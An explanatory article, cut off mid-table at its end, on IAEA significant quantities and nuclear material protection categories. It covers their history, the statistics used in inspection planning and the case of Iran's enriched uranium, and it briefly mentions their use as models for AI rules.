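# IAEA Significant Quantities and the Categories of Nuclear Material Protection, with Their Use as Models for AI Rules

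## What do significant quantities and protection categories govern?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections of civil nuclear programs around the significant quantity (SQ), which is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect whether a state has taken that much material out of civil use. Governments and plant operators use a separate scale, Categories I to III, to decide how heavily they must guard material against theft. Some writers on AI policy now look to both scales as models for duties that would grow with the computing power or AI models a developer holds.

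Significant quantities and protection categories are easy to confuse because both are based on kilograms of the same few materials. The IAEA uses significant quantities to check on the state itself, while the state uses the categories to protect the material from anyone else who might want it.

### Uranium, plutonium and enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 is fissile, which means that a neutron of any energy, even a slow one, can split its nucleus. Fissile atoms sustain the chain reaction in reactors and weapons. Most power reactors need fuel with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, so enrichment plants raise that share. The share itself is also called enrichment, so fuel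 at 5 percent enrichment is 5 percent uranium-235. Enriched uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and at 20 percent or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). The plants leave behind depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in reactors when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239, so any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. Anyone who wants the plutonium must separate it from the spent fuel, which also contains intensely radioactive fission products. This separation is called reprocessing. Reactors can similarly turn thorium, another natural metal, into uranium-233, which is also fissile.

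The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classifies these materials by how much processing they still need before they can be used in a nuclear explosive. Direct-use material, which includes plutonium, HEU and uranium-233, needs no further enrichment or time in a reactor, though it may still need substantial chemical processing. Plutonium oxide powder, mixed oxide fuel (a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides) and the plutonium in spent fuel all count as direct-use material. The IAEA separates irradiated from unirradiated direct-use material because the fission products in spent fuel add time and effort to any attempt to use it. Plutonium that is 80 percent or more plutonium-238, which engineers use as a heat source in spacecraft, is exempt.

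All other nuclear material (LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) is indirect-use material, which a state would have to enrich or irradiate before using it in a weapon. Most of the fresh fuel for the world's power reactors is in this category, so a country can run a large nuclear power industry and own very little material that could go directly into a weapon, at least until it begins to separate plutonium from its spent fuel.

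### The treaty and the inspectors

Under its Statute, in force since 1957, the IAEA promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and runs safeguards, which are checks that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Most of those promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Every other party agrees to accept safeguards and not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

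Each of these other parties carries out the second undertaking by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all source material (natural and depleted uranium, and thorium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever the state has jurisdiction or control. It also covers material the state has failed to declare. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation, but they have volunteered some or all of their civil facilities, and the IAEA may choose which of these to inspect. A third kind of agreement, for states without comprehensive safeguards, covers only particular items, such as a reactor that another country supplied.

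The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 for 2025, in 191 states. That 191 is probably the number of states with agreements rather than the number inspected, since some countries with little or no nuclear material have an older protocol that doesn't require them to admit inspectors.

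Inspectors look for diversion, which the IAEA defines under a comprehensive agreement as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The last phrase lets the agency raise the alarm when material has left peaceful use without explanation, even if it has not found a bomb program. Inspectors also look for plutonium or enriched uranium that a state has produced in a declared plant without reporting it, and for activities that the state has not declared at all. The IAEA reports its conclusions once a year, offering credible assurance but stating that absolute assurance is impossible.

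Such a conclusion needs evidence, which inspectors cannot always get. After American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors could no longer verify material that Iran had earlier declared. In a June 2026 report, the IAEA (2026) described a letter it had sent to Iran that January. The agency had written that it would not be able to conclude that no declared material had been diverted unless it received declarations, reports on the damaged facilities and access to check them. It did not accuse Iran of diversion. Iran answered that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards legally untenable.

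### What a significant quantity is

Inspectors cannot chase every gram, so the IAEA has to say how much missing material its checks should be able to reveal. The IAEA defines an SQ as an approximate figure, the quantity of material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The values, which go back to advice that the agency took decades ago, are these:

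| Class | Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use | Plutonium (less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Direct-use | Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Direct-use | HEU (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Indirect-use | LEU (below 20 percent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Indirect-use | Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Indirect-use | Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
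| Indirect-use | Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The plutonium figure counts the whole element, whatever its mix of isotopes. The figures for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium in one SQ depends on its enrichment. One SQ is about 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent enrichment and 125 kg at exactly 20 percent. Just below 20 percent, where the LEU value applies, it is about 375 kg. For reactor fuel at 5 percent, it is 1,500 kg. The SQ for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which contains some 70 kg of uranium-235, roughly the same amount as in one SQ of LEU.

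An SQ is a planning figure that the IAEA has fixed by convention. It describes how much material a state would have to remove from a civil plant, which is more than would end up in a finished device because the figure includes an allowance for losses during conversion and manufacture. The IAEA warns in the Glossary against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, the smallest mass of a fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Critical mass is a physical quantity that varies with the material's shape and surroundings.

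The IAEA uses the SQ to decide how closely to check a plant. Inspections should be thorough enough to support the conclusion that nobody has diverted one SQ or more. The SQ is not a legal limit on what a country may own. The fresh fuel in the core of one large power reactor contains dozens of SQs of LEU, and a state with a comprehensive agreement may hold that much, or far more, provided that it declares the material and lets inspectors verify it. The agreement also covers holdings below one SQ, because it applies to all nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA states in the foreword to the Glossary, which lists the SQ values, that the document has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes over what a safeguards agreement means.

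An SQ is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a weapon cannot be excluded, and for plutonium it is 8 kg. The most persistent misreading treats this as the minimum needed for a weapon, but the IAEA does not say that a smaller amount would be too little. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) rejects this reading and also a milder one, that an SQ is roughly what one Nagasaki-type bomb would take. Moore found the milder version in an article by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and attributes it to a wish to keep things simple. As evidence that the figure depends on assumptions, he notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium rather than 8 because it assumes a different adversary. Whether the IAEA's values are too high has long been disputed, but the two bodies can use different figures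 without either being wrong about the physics.

News reports often treat SQs as a count of bombs. In June 2026 Shafaq News, relaying Reuters, reported that Iran had yet to account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about 10 nuclear weapons if enriched further. At 60 percent, that uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over 10 SQs at 25 kg each, which matches the reported number of weapons. The figure is harmless as a rough indication of scale, but it does not estimate what Iranian engineers could build, which would depend on their skill, how much material they lost in processing and the design they chose.

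### Protection against theft and sabotage

Safeguards do very little to stop a thief. The IAEA's tools mostly record and reveal what has happened. Xinhua lists nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals that inspectors verified in 2025. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container. States and their plant operators prevent the theft or sabotage of nuclear material through physical protection, which includes fences, locks, guards and alarms.

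The IAEA's role in physical protection is to advise states. Its main text is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), better known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, which offers states and their regulators guidance on setting up and maintaining a protection regime. It also sets out the protection categories. Broadly, the more weapon-usable material an operator holds in one place, the higher the category and the stricter the protection, with Category I at the top. Each government assesses the threats it faces, writes its own rules for operators and enforces them with its own inspectors. No international inspectorate has a right to visit sites and check their protection.

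The guidance has some backing in treaty law. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, was the first binding agreement on the subject. *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), written from inside Australia's safeguards office, describes the convention's provisions as high-level, dealing mainly with what states must protect and leaving how to protect it to INFCIRC/225. The original convention dealt mostly with material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 extends states' duties to material in domestic use and storage and to protecting nuclear facilities from sabotage.

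The recommendations acquire legal force through trade. Everton and colleagues explain that every Australian agreement to supply uranium binds the buyer to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material it receives, and that the United States and Canada include similar terms in their agreements. American export regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, also require a recipient country's security measures to be at least comparable to the current recommendations. A country that wants to import nuclear fuel may therefore find it hard to reject the recommendations. Occasionally, the supplier can also check security on site. An arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing provides for consultation visits, during which officials may view a protected area's perimeter, access points and central alarm station, and then write a confidential joint report. These visits depend on an agreement between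 two governments and fall well short of the standing right of inspection that the IAEA has under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The division of labor depends on who the adversary is. A state's guards take its orders, so only an outsider can credibly check whether a government is diverting its own plutonium. Outside inspectors who visit at intervals cannot stop an armed gang, and few governments would let a foreign body command the guards at their nuclear plants. A shortage in a plant's material accounts concerns both systems, because an inspector cannot determine from the figures alone whether the government or a thief took the missing material.

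A plant that makes plutonium fuel in a non-nuclear-weapon state is subject to both systems. IAEA inspectors check its records against its stocks, and the national regulator makes the operator pay for barriers and guards. A weapons factory in one of the five nuclear-weapon states has guards but no IAEA safeguards, because those states' voluntary offers cover only civil sites. The two systems also use different thresholds. Category I begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium, a quarter of an SQ. A laboratory with 3 kg of separated plutonium therefore holds less than half the amount around which the IAEA plans its inspections, but international recommendations call for it to have the strictest protection.

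## Where did the figures of 8 kg and 25 kg come from?

The IAEA traces the figures of 8 kg and 25 kg to a United Nations report of October 1967, published about nine months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. By 1977 the agency was using them as provisional figures for planning inspections, and it still uses them.

### The 1967 report

A group of experts wrote the report for Secretary-General U Thant. Hansard (1967), the record of the British Parliament, gives its number as A/6858 and its subject as the effects of nuclear weapons and the security and economic implications of acquiring them. The experts judged that, besides the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, only about seven could pay for even a modest nuclear armament without diverting a major part of their technical resources from constructive work. They also expected the world's power reactors to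 be producing enough plutonium by 1980 for thousands of bombs a year, an estimate that requires a figure for the amount of material in one weapon.

The IAEA later cited the report as its source for what it called threshold amounts. In its *Bulletin* in 1980, the IAEA explained that a threshold amount is roughly the quantity of special fissionable material needed for one nuclear explosive device. The amounts were 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233 and 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures were for weapon-quality material, meaning plutonium that is more than 95 percent plutonium-239 and uranium enriched to at least 90 to 95 percent.

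The IAEA cites the UN document in a footnote to a booklet from about 1983. The footnote gives the document's number and title but no page or calculation, so a reader cannot tell from it how the experts arrived at the amounts. The booklet and the *Bulletin* also differ slightly on uranium, since the 25 kg refers to the whole metal in one and only to the uranium-235 in the other. At such high enrichment the difference is at most 2.5 kg, which matters little because the figure was always approximate.

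### An undefined phrase in the model agreement

Once the treaty was in force, the IAEA needed a standard text for its agreements with the states that had renounced nuclear weapons. Its Board of Governors approved one in the early 1970s, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, inspectors aim for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the risk of early detection should deter a state from trying. The agency's older safeguards document, designed mainly for individual plants and shipments, contained no explicit technical objective.

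Paragraph 28 does not specify how much material is significant or how soon detection must come to be timely. An advisory group of technical experts was given the job of defining the key terms, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The paper, which is critical of the inspection system, is by Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

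Inspectors soon needed numbers. The books of a plant that handles plutonium powder or solution never match the measured stock exactly, because every measurement has some error, and without a number inspectors cannot decide whether a mismatch of 2 kg deserves an investigation. The problem grew in the late 1970s, when leading industrial states ratified the treaty and brought their large nuclear industries under safeguards. From 1977 the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, also had to summarize its inspection findings for the Board in a special report, so it needed a standard for judging its own work.

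### Four terms that needed numbers

The advisers were the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). In its *Bulletin* in 1977, the IAEA described them as outside consultants helping the Secretariat work out criteria for evaluating inspection reports. The group spent several years on paragraph 28 and identified four terms that needed numbers. Three come from the paragraph's wording. The fourth, the chance of a false alarm, is only implicit, because a system that can detect diversion can also wrongly indicate that a state has broken its agreement.

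| Term | Parameter | Value in use by the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities | Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU |
| Timely detection | Detection time | Similar to the conversion time, from 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU metal up to about a year for natural uranium or LEU |
| Risk of early detection | Detection probability | 90 to 95 percent |
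| Raising a false alarm | False alarm probability | Below 5 percent |

A quantity alone would have been of little use, because the four parameters constrain one another. If the errors in a plant's plutonium accounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, inspectors must disregard any apparent shortage smaller than about 1.65σ to hold false alarms to 5 percent. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.65σ, for a total of about 3.3σ, before they have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a loss of 8 kg therefore requires a σ of no more than about 2.4 kg. With a smaller SQ, the plant would need better measurements, or the IAEA would have to accept more false alarms or a lower chance of detection.

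SAGSI submitted its values to the IAEA in 1977. According to Cochran, the group carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis. The Secretariat presented them to the Board in its safeguards report for that year.

Accounts differ on whether SAGSI originated the quantities. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) credits the group with recommending them. The IAEA wrote in 1980 that SAGSI had confirmed, "on a preliminary basis", values that the Secretariat was already using. Both can be true if SAGSI recommended values that were already in use. That is the more likely explanation, because the three values for direct-use material match the threshold amounts that the agency traced to 1967, and a fresh technical study would probably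 not have produced exactly the same numbers.

The IAEA acknowledged in the booklet that nobody could deduce the four parameters "from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to play a part in selecting them. It intended to use the values until it had developed better ones. That work was already under way in 1978, when *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards*, by three of its staff (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978), described a system of technical criteria that the agency was developing to clarify the objective.

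### What the values assume

The IAEA started from the kind of adversary it had to detect, a government that wanted a nuclear explosive. Such a government would need a relatively large quantity of material, but the agency noted in the booklet that guards protecting material against thieves and terrorists may have to treat even a small amount as significant, for instance because plutonium is so toxic.

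The SQ values relate to a state's first nuclear explosive, according to a 1992 IAEA paper by Thomas Shea that Cochran and Paine quote. The agency added in the booklet that it was using "significant" only in a technical sense. The loss of one SQ might have serious political and local military consequences in one country without nuclear weapons and much smaller ones in another, and it would have almost none in a country that already had an arsenal.

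The values also include the allowance for losses in conversion and manufacture, but the IAEA does not say in the booklet how much of the 8 kg is allowance. This makes the figure hard to check, because a reader who thinks 8 kg is too high or too low cannot tell whether to dispute the allowance or the amount that would end up in the device.

In another footnote, the IAEA acknowledged that more advanced techniques available to the nuclear-weapon states could "significantly" lower the threshold amounts, but it set these aside as special cases. Cochran and Paine reply that such techniques stopped being special long ago, and much of the later criticism of the values depends on that point.

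The agency made a more cautious assumption about time. Its conversion times apply to a state that has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts of its device and is waiting only for the plutonium or uranium. The agency therefore assumes a state that is well prepared but needs as much material as a novice would. One country could fit both descriptions, because a government might spend years getting ready to build a simple first weapon. Assuming a well-prepared state shortens the time in which inspectors must detect a diversion, but assuming modest skill raises the smallest amount they must be able to detect.

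Finally, the IAEA applied the threshold weights to far more than weapon-grade material. Plants under safeguards hold plutonium and uranium in many isotopic mixtures, and the agency wanted one figure for each broad class, so it kept 25 kg for the uranium-235 in all HEU and 8 kg for nearly all plutonium, which it regards as equally "sensitive", as Shea and Chitumbo (1993) put it in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. Inspectors therefore don't have to work out a separate SQ for every batch, but the figures are less precise. The 75 kg figure for the uranium-235 in LEU does not come from a threshold amount, because nobody can make an explosive directly from LEU.

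### From provisional guideline to reference work

In 1980 the IAEA published its first *Safeguards Glossary*, which included the SAGSI values. New editions followed in 1987, 2001 and 2022, and the last two give the same values as the 1980 *Bulletin*.

The wording around the numbers has changed slightly since 1980, when the definition of an SQ contained the phrase "taking into account any conversion process involved". By 2001 the IAEA had dropped the phrase and used a separate sentence to cover losses in conversion and manufacture and to warn against confusing an SQ with a critical mass. The SQ entries in the 2001 and 2022 editions omit the threshold amounts, the assumption of a first device and the word "provisional". However, the IAEA calls the values those "currently in use", which allows for others.

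The agency has also come to use the figure more widely. In 2001 it described an acquisition path as a way a state might obtain material usable in a nuclear explosive, without specifying an amount. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA defines the path as a series of steps toward one SQ of such material in metallic form. It analyzes these paths for whole countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, so a number that began as a guideline for checking plants now also affects how the agency assesses a state's entire nuclear program. Changing the SQ would therefore affect more of the system today than in 1977.

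### How 8 kg came to mean one bomb

Cochran and Paine observed in 1995 that the public, the media and policymakers were using the official SQ values to estimate what a country or a terrorist group could build. They themselves described the SQ as the quantity "said to represent the minimum amount" from which somebody could make a device directly.

Moore objects that the IAEA never called an SQ a minimum. This is true of the definition, but the agency's older publications gave readers good reason to mistake it for one. In the 1980 *Bulletin*, a table of threshold amounts is directly above the table of SQs, with the same three numbers for direct-use material. The booklet describes the threshold amounts as the agency's estimate of what "even a single nuclear explosive device" would take. A reader who saw 8 kg given both as the estimate for one device and as the SQ could reasonably have concluded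 that one SQ was one bomb. The qualifications were in the footnotes. Later summaries for the general public were even shorter. In a fact sheet on safeguards, the IAEA (2015) explained the term in a one-sentence note that leaves out both the allowance for losses and the assumption that the bomb-maker is a beginner.

A round, agreed figure that is the same for every country is convenient for planning inspections. But an analyst who divides a country's stock by the SQ wants to know how many weapons that country could make, which depends on national differences that the IAEA deliberately left out when it set the values.

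The allowance for losses also distorts estimates of more than one weapon. Cochran and Paine point out that a good part of the material lost in manufacture is technically recoverable. A state making a second and a third weapon could therefore reuse some of its scrap, but dividing its stock of material by the SQ applies the full allowance to every weapon.

Cochran gave the example of 375 kg of uranium enriched to about 20 percent, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and so counts as one SQ of LEU. If a state enriched it further, to weapon grade, it would have about 80 kg of HEU, or roughly three SQs. The increase is defensible for planning inspections, because the state would first have to put the LEU through an enrichment plant, and the IAEA counts on that extra step to give inspectors more chances of detection. But an analyst who treated each SQ as a bomb would have to report that the country's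 potential arsenal had tripled, although it had not acquired any more uranium.

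## How does a significant quantity set the inspections a state receives?

Inspectors use the SQ to decide how much material to check at a plant and how often to return. The IAEA sets an inspection goal for each facility, with a quantity component and a timeliness component that both use one SQ. Under the quantity component, inspectors must do enough work to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more during a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings, which is usually about a year. They must also be able to conclude that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material in that time. Under the timeliness component, inspectors return between stocktakings to rule out the diversion of one SQ in a single action, which the agency calls abrupt diversion.

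The goal belongs to a set of rules called the Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995. For each type of facility, the Criteria list what inspectors should verify, how thoroughly and how often, according to the kind and amount of material there. They are based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into weapon components, whatever inspectors know about its industry. Two identical plutonium stores in different countries would therefore get the same inspections.

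### Conversion times and return visits

How soon inspectors should return depends on the conversion time, which is the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. Conversion takes months for spent fuel but only days for plutonium metal, so inspectors have less time to notice that the metal is missing. The goals in the last column of the table below come from the 2001 Glossary, as Cochran quotes them.

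| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixed oxide fuel or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| LEU, natural and depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Conversion takes about one week for pure compounds and up to three for mixtures and scrap. These times don't include moving the material to the conversion plant or assembling the device. Taken literally, the timeliness goals mean about twelve visits a year to a store of separated plutonium, four to a pond of spent fuel and one to a stock of natural uranium. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

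Cochran accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, which he compared with American experience in 1945, but he considers three weeks for compounds too long. He is puzzled that the goal for both is a month. If a well-prepared state took plutonium metal the day after a visit, it could finish the components about three weeks before the next one. He also objects that even a month is too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would have to report to the Board, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before anyone could pressure the government. Weekly visits would address the first problem but still leave too little time for diplomacy. They would also cost far more, and Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member states already kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

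The goals may still deter a government that expects to be discovered soon after the fact, even if that would be too late to stop it. The IAEA counts deterrence among the aims of safeguards but calls it essentially impossible to quantify.

### Counting and sampling items

At most power reactors and many storage facilities, nuclear material stays in separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans. The operator lists every item, and inspectors compare the list with the accounts and with what is in the building. All three should match exactly, so somebody has to investigate any difference, even if it may be only an accounting mistake.

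Counting cannot show whether a can still contains what its label says, so inspectors also measure a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of items that would have to be empty for the goal quantity to be missing. Suppose that a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. One SQ of 8 kg is the content of four cans, so D is 4. For a 95 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, β is 0.05 and inspectors must measure 106 cans. If the agency accepts a 50 percent chance, 32 cans are enough.

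The SQ enters the formula through D. If the SQ for plutonium were 4 kg, two empty cans would make up the goal quantity, and the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of detection would grow from 106 cans to 156. A smaller SQ would therefore mean more inspection work at the same store. The formula also assumes that measurement error is negligible. Where it isn't, inspectors divide the sample among several methods, from quick checks that would reveal an empty can to precise measurements that could show a small shortage.

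### Balancing the books at a bulk plant

Plants that reprocess spent fuel, enrich uranium or make fuel handle nuclear material as liquid, gas or powder. Operators cannot count it, so they have to measure it, and they balance their books much as a shop does at the end of the year:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The closing stock is the amount the operator measures, and material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, its books show 400 kg. If the operator measures 385 kg, MUF is 15 kg. A negative MUF would mean an apparent gain.

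Each of the four terms contains measurement error, so MUF in a bulk plant is rarely zero. The IAEA combines these errors into a standard deviation for the whole balance, σ, and tests whether measurement error alone could plausibly explain the MUF. With the 5 percent false alarm rate and 95 percent chance of detection used earlier, a MUF above about 1.65σ triggers the alarm, and the smallest detectable loss is about 3.3σ.

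The largest commercial plants handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in 800 tonnes of spent fuel from ordinary power reactors, which contains about 1 percent plutonium. If the error of such a plant's annual balance is 1 percent of throughput, σ is 80 kg. The alarm then goes off at 132 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 264 kg, or 33 SQs.

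| Loss to detect with 95 percent probability | Largest σ allowed | σ as a share of yearly throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 264 kg (33 SQs) | 80 kg | 1 percent |
| 132 kg (16.5 SQs) | 40 kg | 0.5 percent |
| 8 kg (1 SQ) | 2.4 kg | 0.03 percent |
| 4 kg (half an SQ) | 1.2 kg | 0.015 percent |

With an error of 1 percent, the annual balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of one SQ (8 kg). The alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time if 8 kg were missing, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing. To meet the target for 8 kg, the operator would have to measure more than thirty times as precisely. If the SQ were halved, the operator would have to measure more than sixty times as precisely.

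The IAEA now gives 1 percent as an example of the low false alarm rates it generally chooses. A lower rate means fewer needless investigations for operators but makes losses harder to detect. With a 1 percent false alarm rate and the same 95 percent chance of detection, the smallest detectable loss is about 4σ, which at this plant is 318 kg, or 40 SQs.

An error of 1 percent is the IAEA's own standard for a plutonium reprocessing plant, though the agency set it in the 1970s from operating experience at the time. The corresponding figures are 0.5 percent for plants that make plutonium fuel and 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment. Cochran put the MUF of reprocessing plants at about 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. MUF is the discrepancy itself and not its standard deviation, so his range is only a rough check, but it suggests that 1 percent is the right order of magnitude. Neither figure was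 measured at a particular modern plant, and a good one may do better. But even an error of 0.2 percent would leave σ at 16 kg and the smallest detectable loss at about 53 kg, or more than 6 SQs.

Better instruments help less than one might expect because measurement errors can be random or systematic. Suppose the plant measures its 8,000 kg in 400 batches of 20 kg, with an error of 1 percent, or 0.2 kg, on each. If the errors are random and independent, many cancel, and the error of the total is only 4 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 percent high on every batch, the errors add up to 80 kg. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which an operator can reduce only by calibrating against better standards.

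### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

An operator can also detect smaller losses by balancing its material accounts more often. In a month the same plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1 percent error is 6.7 kg and the smallest detectable loss is about 22 kg, a little under 3 SQs. In a week it handles about 154 kg, and the smallest detectable loss falls to around 5 kg, less than one SQ.

These figures are too favorable because they leave out the error in each measurement of the plutonium in tanks and pipes, which does not shrink when the interval is shorter. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test had a false alarm rate of 5 percent and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46 percent with monthly tests and 93 percent with weekly tests. To prevent this, the agency would have to raise the alarm threshold, which would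 give up part of the gain from testing more often. More frequent balances mainly help inspectors detect a sudden loss in time. They help much less in detecting the total loss over a year, because a systematic error that repeats every month adds up.

Seals and cameras provide evidence that does not depend on weighing. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can usually rely on their last measurement of its contents. Some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings. When a yearly check falls during such a run, inspectors can leave the sealed core closed and verify the fuel when the operator next opens it. Cameras can record an unexpected movement of material. Neither measures how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank, so neither reduces σ.

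Inspectors also measure some of the material themselves, because a dishonest operator's books might still balance, and they check that the plant matches the design the state has declared. At a large reprocessing plant, the annual balance alone cannot establish that one SQ is not missing, so inspectors have to base that conclusion on all of this evidence together.

### States with very little material

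Roughly a hundred countries have attached a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive safeguards agreement. The protocol's standard text dates from 1974. It suspends most of the agreement's detailed duties, including routine inspections, while a state has very little nuclear material and none of it in a nuclear facility. The state must still keep its material in peaceful use and notify the IAEA before it stops meeting these conditions.

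The limits are 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and a combined 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. The natural uranium and thorium limits each equal one SQ. The plutonium limit is an eighth of an SQ, so a state loses the exemption well before it has the full SQ that inspectors plan around.

Under the original protocol, a state did not have to send the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and the agency had no right to make routine inspections to check that the state qualified. The Board revised the protocol in September 2005 to correct this weakness. Under the new text, a state must submit an initial report, tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and accept inspections. A state that already has a facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies. But the Board cannot impose the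 revision on states that signed the original, and some have never agreed to it.

Saudi Arabia was one of the last countries to obtain the original version of the protocol, which the Board approved for it in June 2005. In July 2024 the Saudi government asked the IAEA to rescind it. The country was completing a small research reactor in Riyadh, and bringing nuclear fuel into the reactor would have ended the exemption anyway. A state with a nuclear facility cannot use the protocol, even if its holdings are far below one SQ. Without the protocol, Saudi Arabia has to report on its nuclear material and admit inspectors as other states with comprehensive agreements do.

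### From single plants to whole states

In the early 1990s inspectors found that some states with comprehensive agreements, most notably Iraq, had nuclear material and activities at locations they had not declared. Inspectors could not find secret plants by applying the SQ at declared ones. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement under which states provide more information and admit inspectors to more places. If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999.

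In the early 2000s the agency also began to write a separate inspection plan for each country, known as a state-level approach. Its analysts start by mapping the ways the state could acquire one SQ of weapon-usable metal, called acquisition paths. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, a path might start with declared material or use only undeclared plants. The analysts do not judge whether the government intends to follow any of these paths.

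The analysts then set technical objectives for detecting activity along the paths, decide which objectives deserve most effort, and give each one a performance target. The IAEA's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period. Finally, the analysts choose inspections and other checks to meet the targets and schedule them in an annual plan.

The SQ is the same for every state, but the detection time and inspection effort can vary. The 2001 Glossary defined detection time as the longest period that might pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a path to material for a weapon, for example before the state completes the path. A country with a reprocessing plant could turn spent fuel into plutonium metal sooner than one that would first have to build such a plant,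 so inspectors may need to check its spent fuel more often.

The IAEA considers six factors: the state's safeguards agreement and the conclusions the agency has drawn about it, its nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting system, the measures inspectors can use there, its cooperation, and the agency's past experience in the country. Russia and several other governments objected while the agency was developing the system, fearing that inspectors would treat states differently for political reasons. The IAEA answers that the list is exhaustive, that it assesses the factors objectively, and that the system gives it no new rights. The plans for individual states are internal documents, so outsiders cannot easily test this answer and cannot tell what chance of detecting one SQ the agency aims for in a particular country.

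### Iran's enriched uranium

The IAEA has estimated how much enriched uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attacks, but does not know where that material is now. The estimate is in the agency's June report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The table covers uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, and leaves out another 834.4 kg of uranium in other forms. The figures in the last two columns are upper limits, based on the assumption that each batch was at the top of its enrichment range.

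| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
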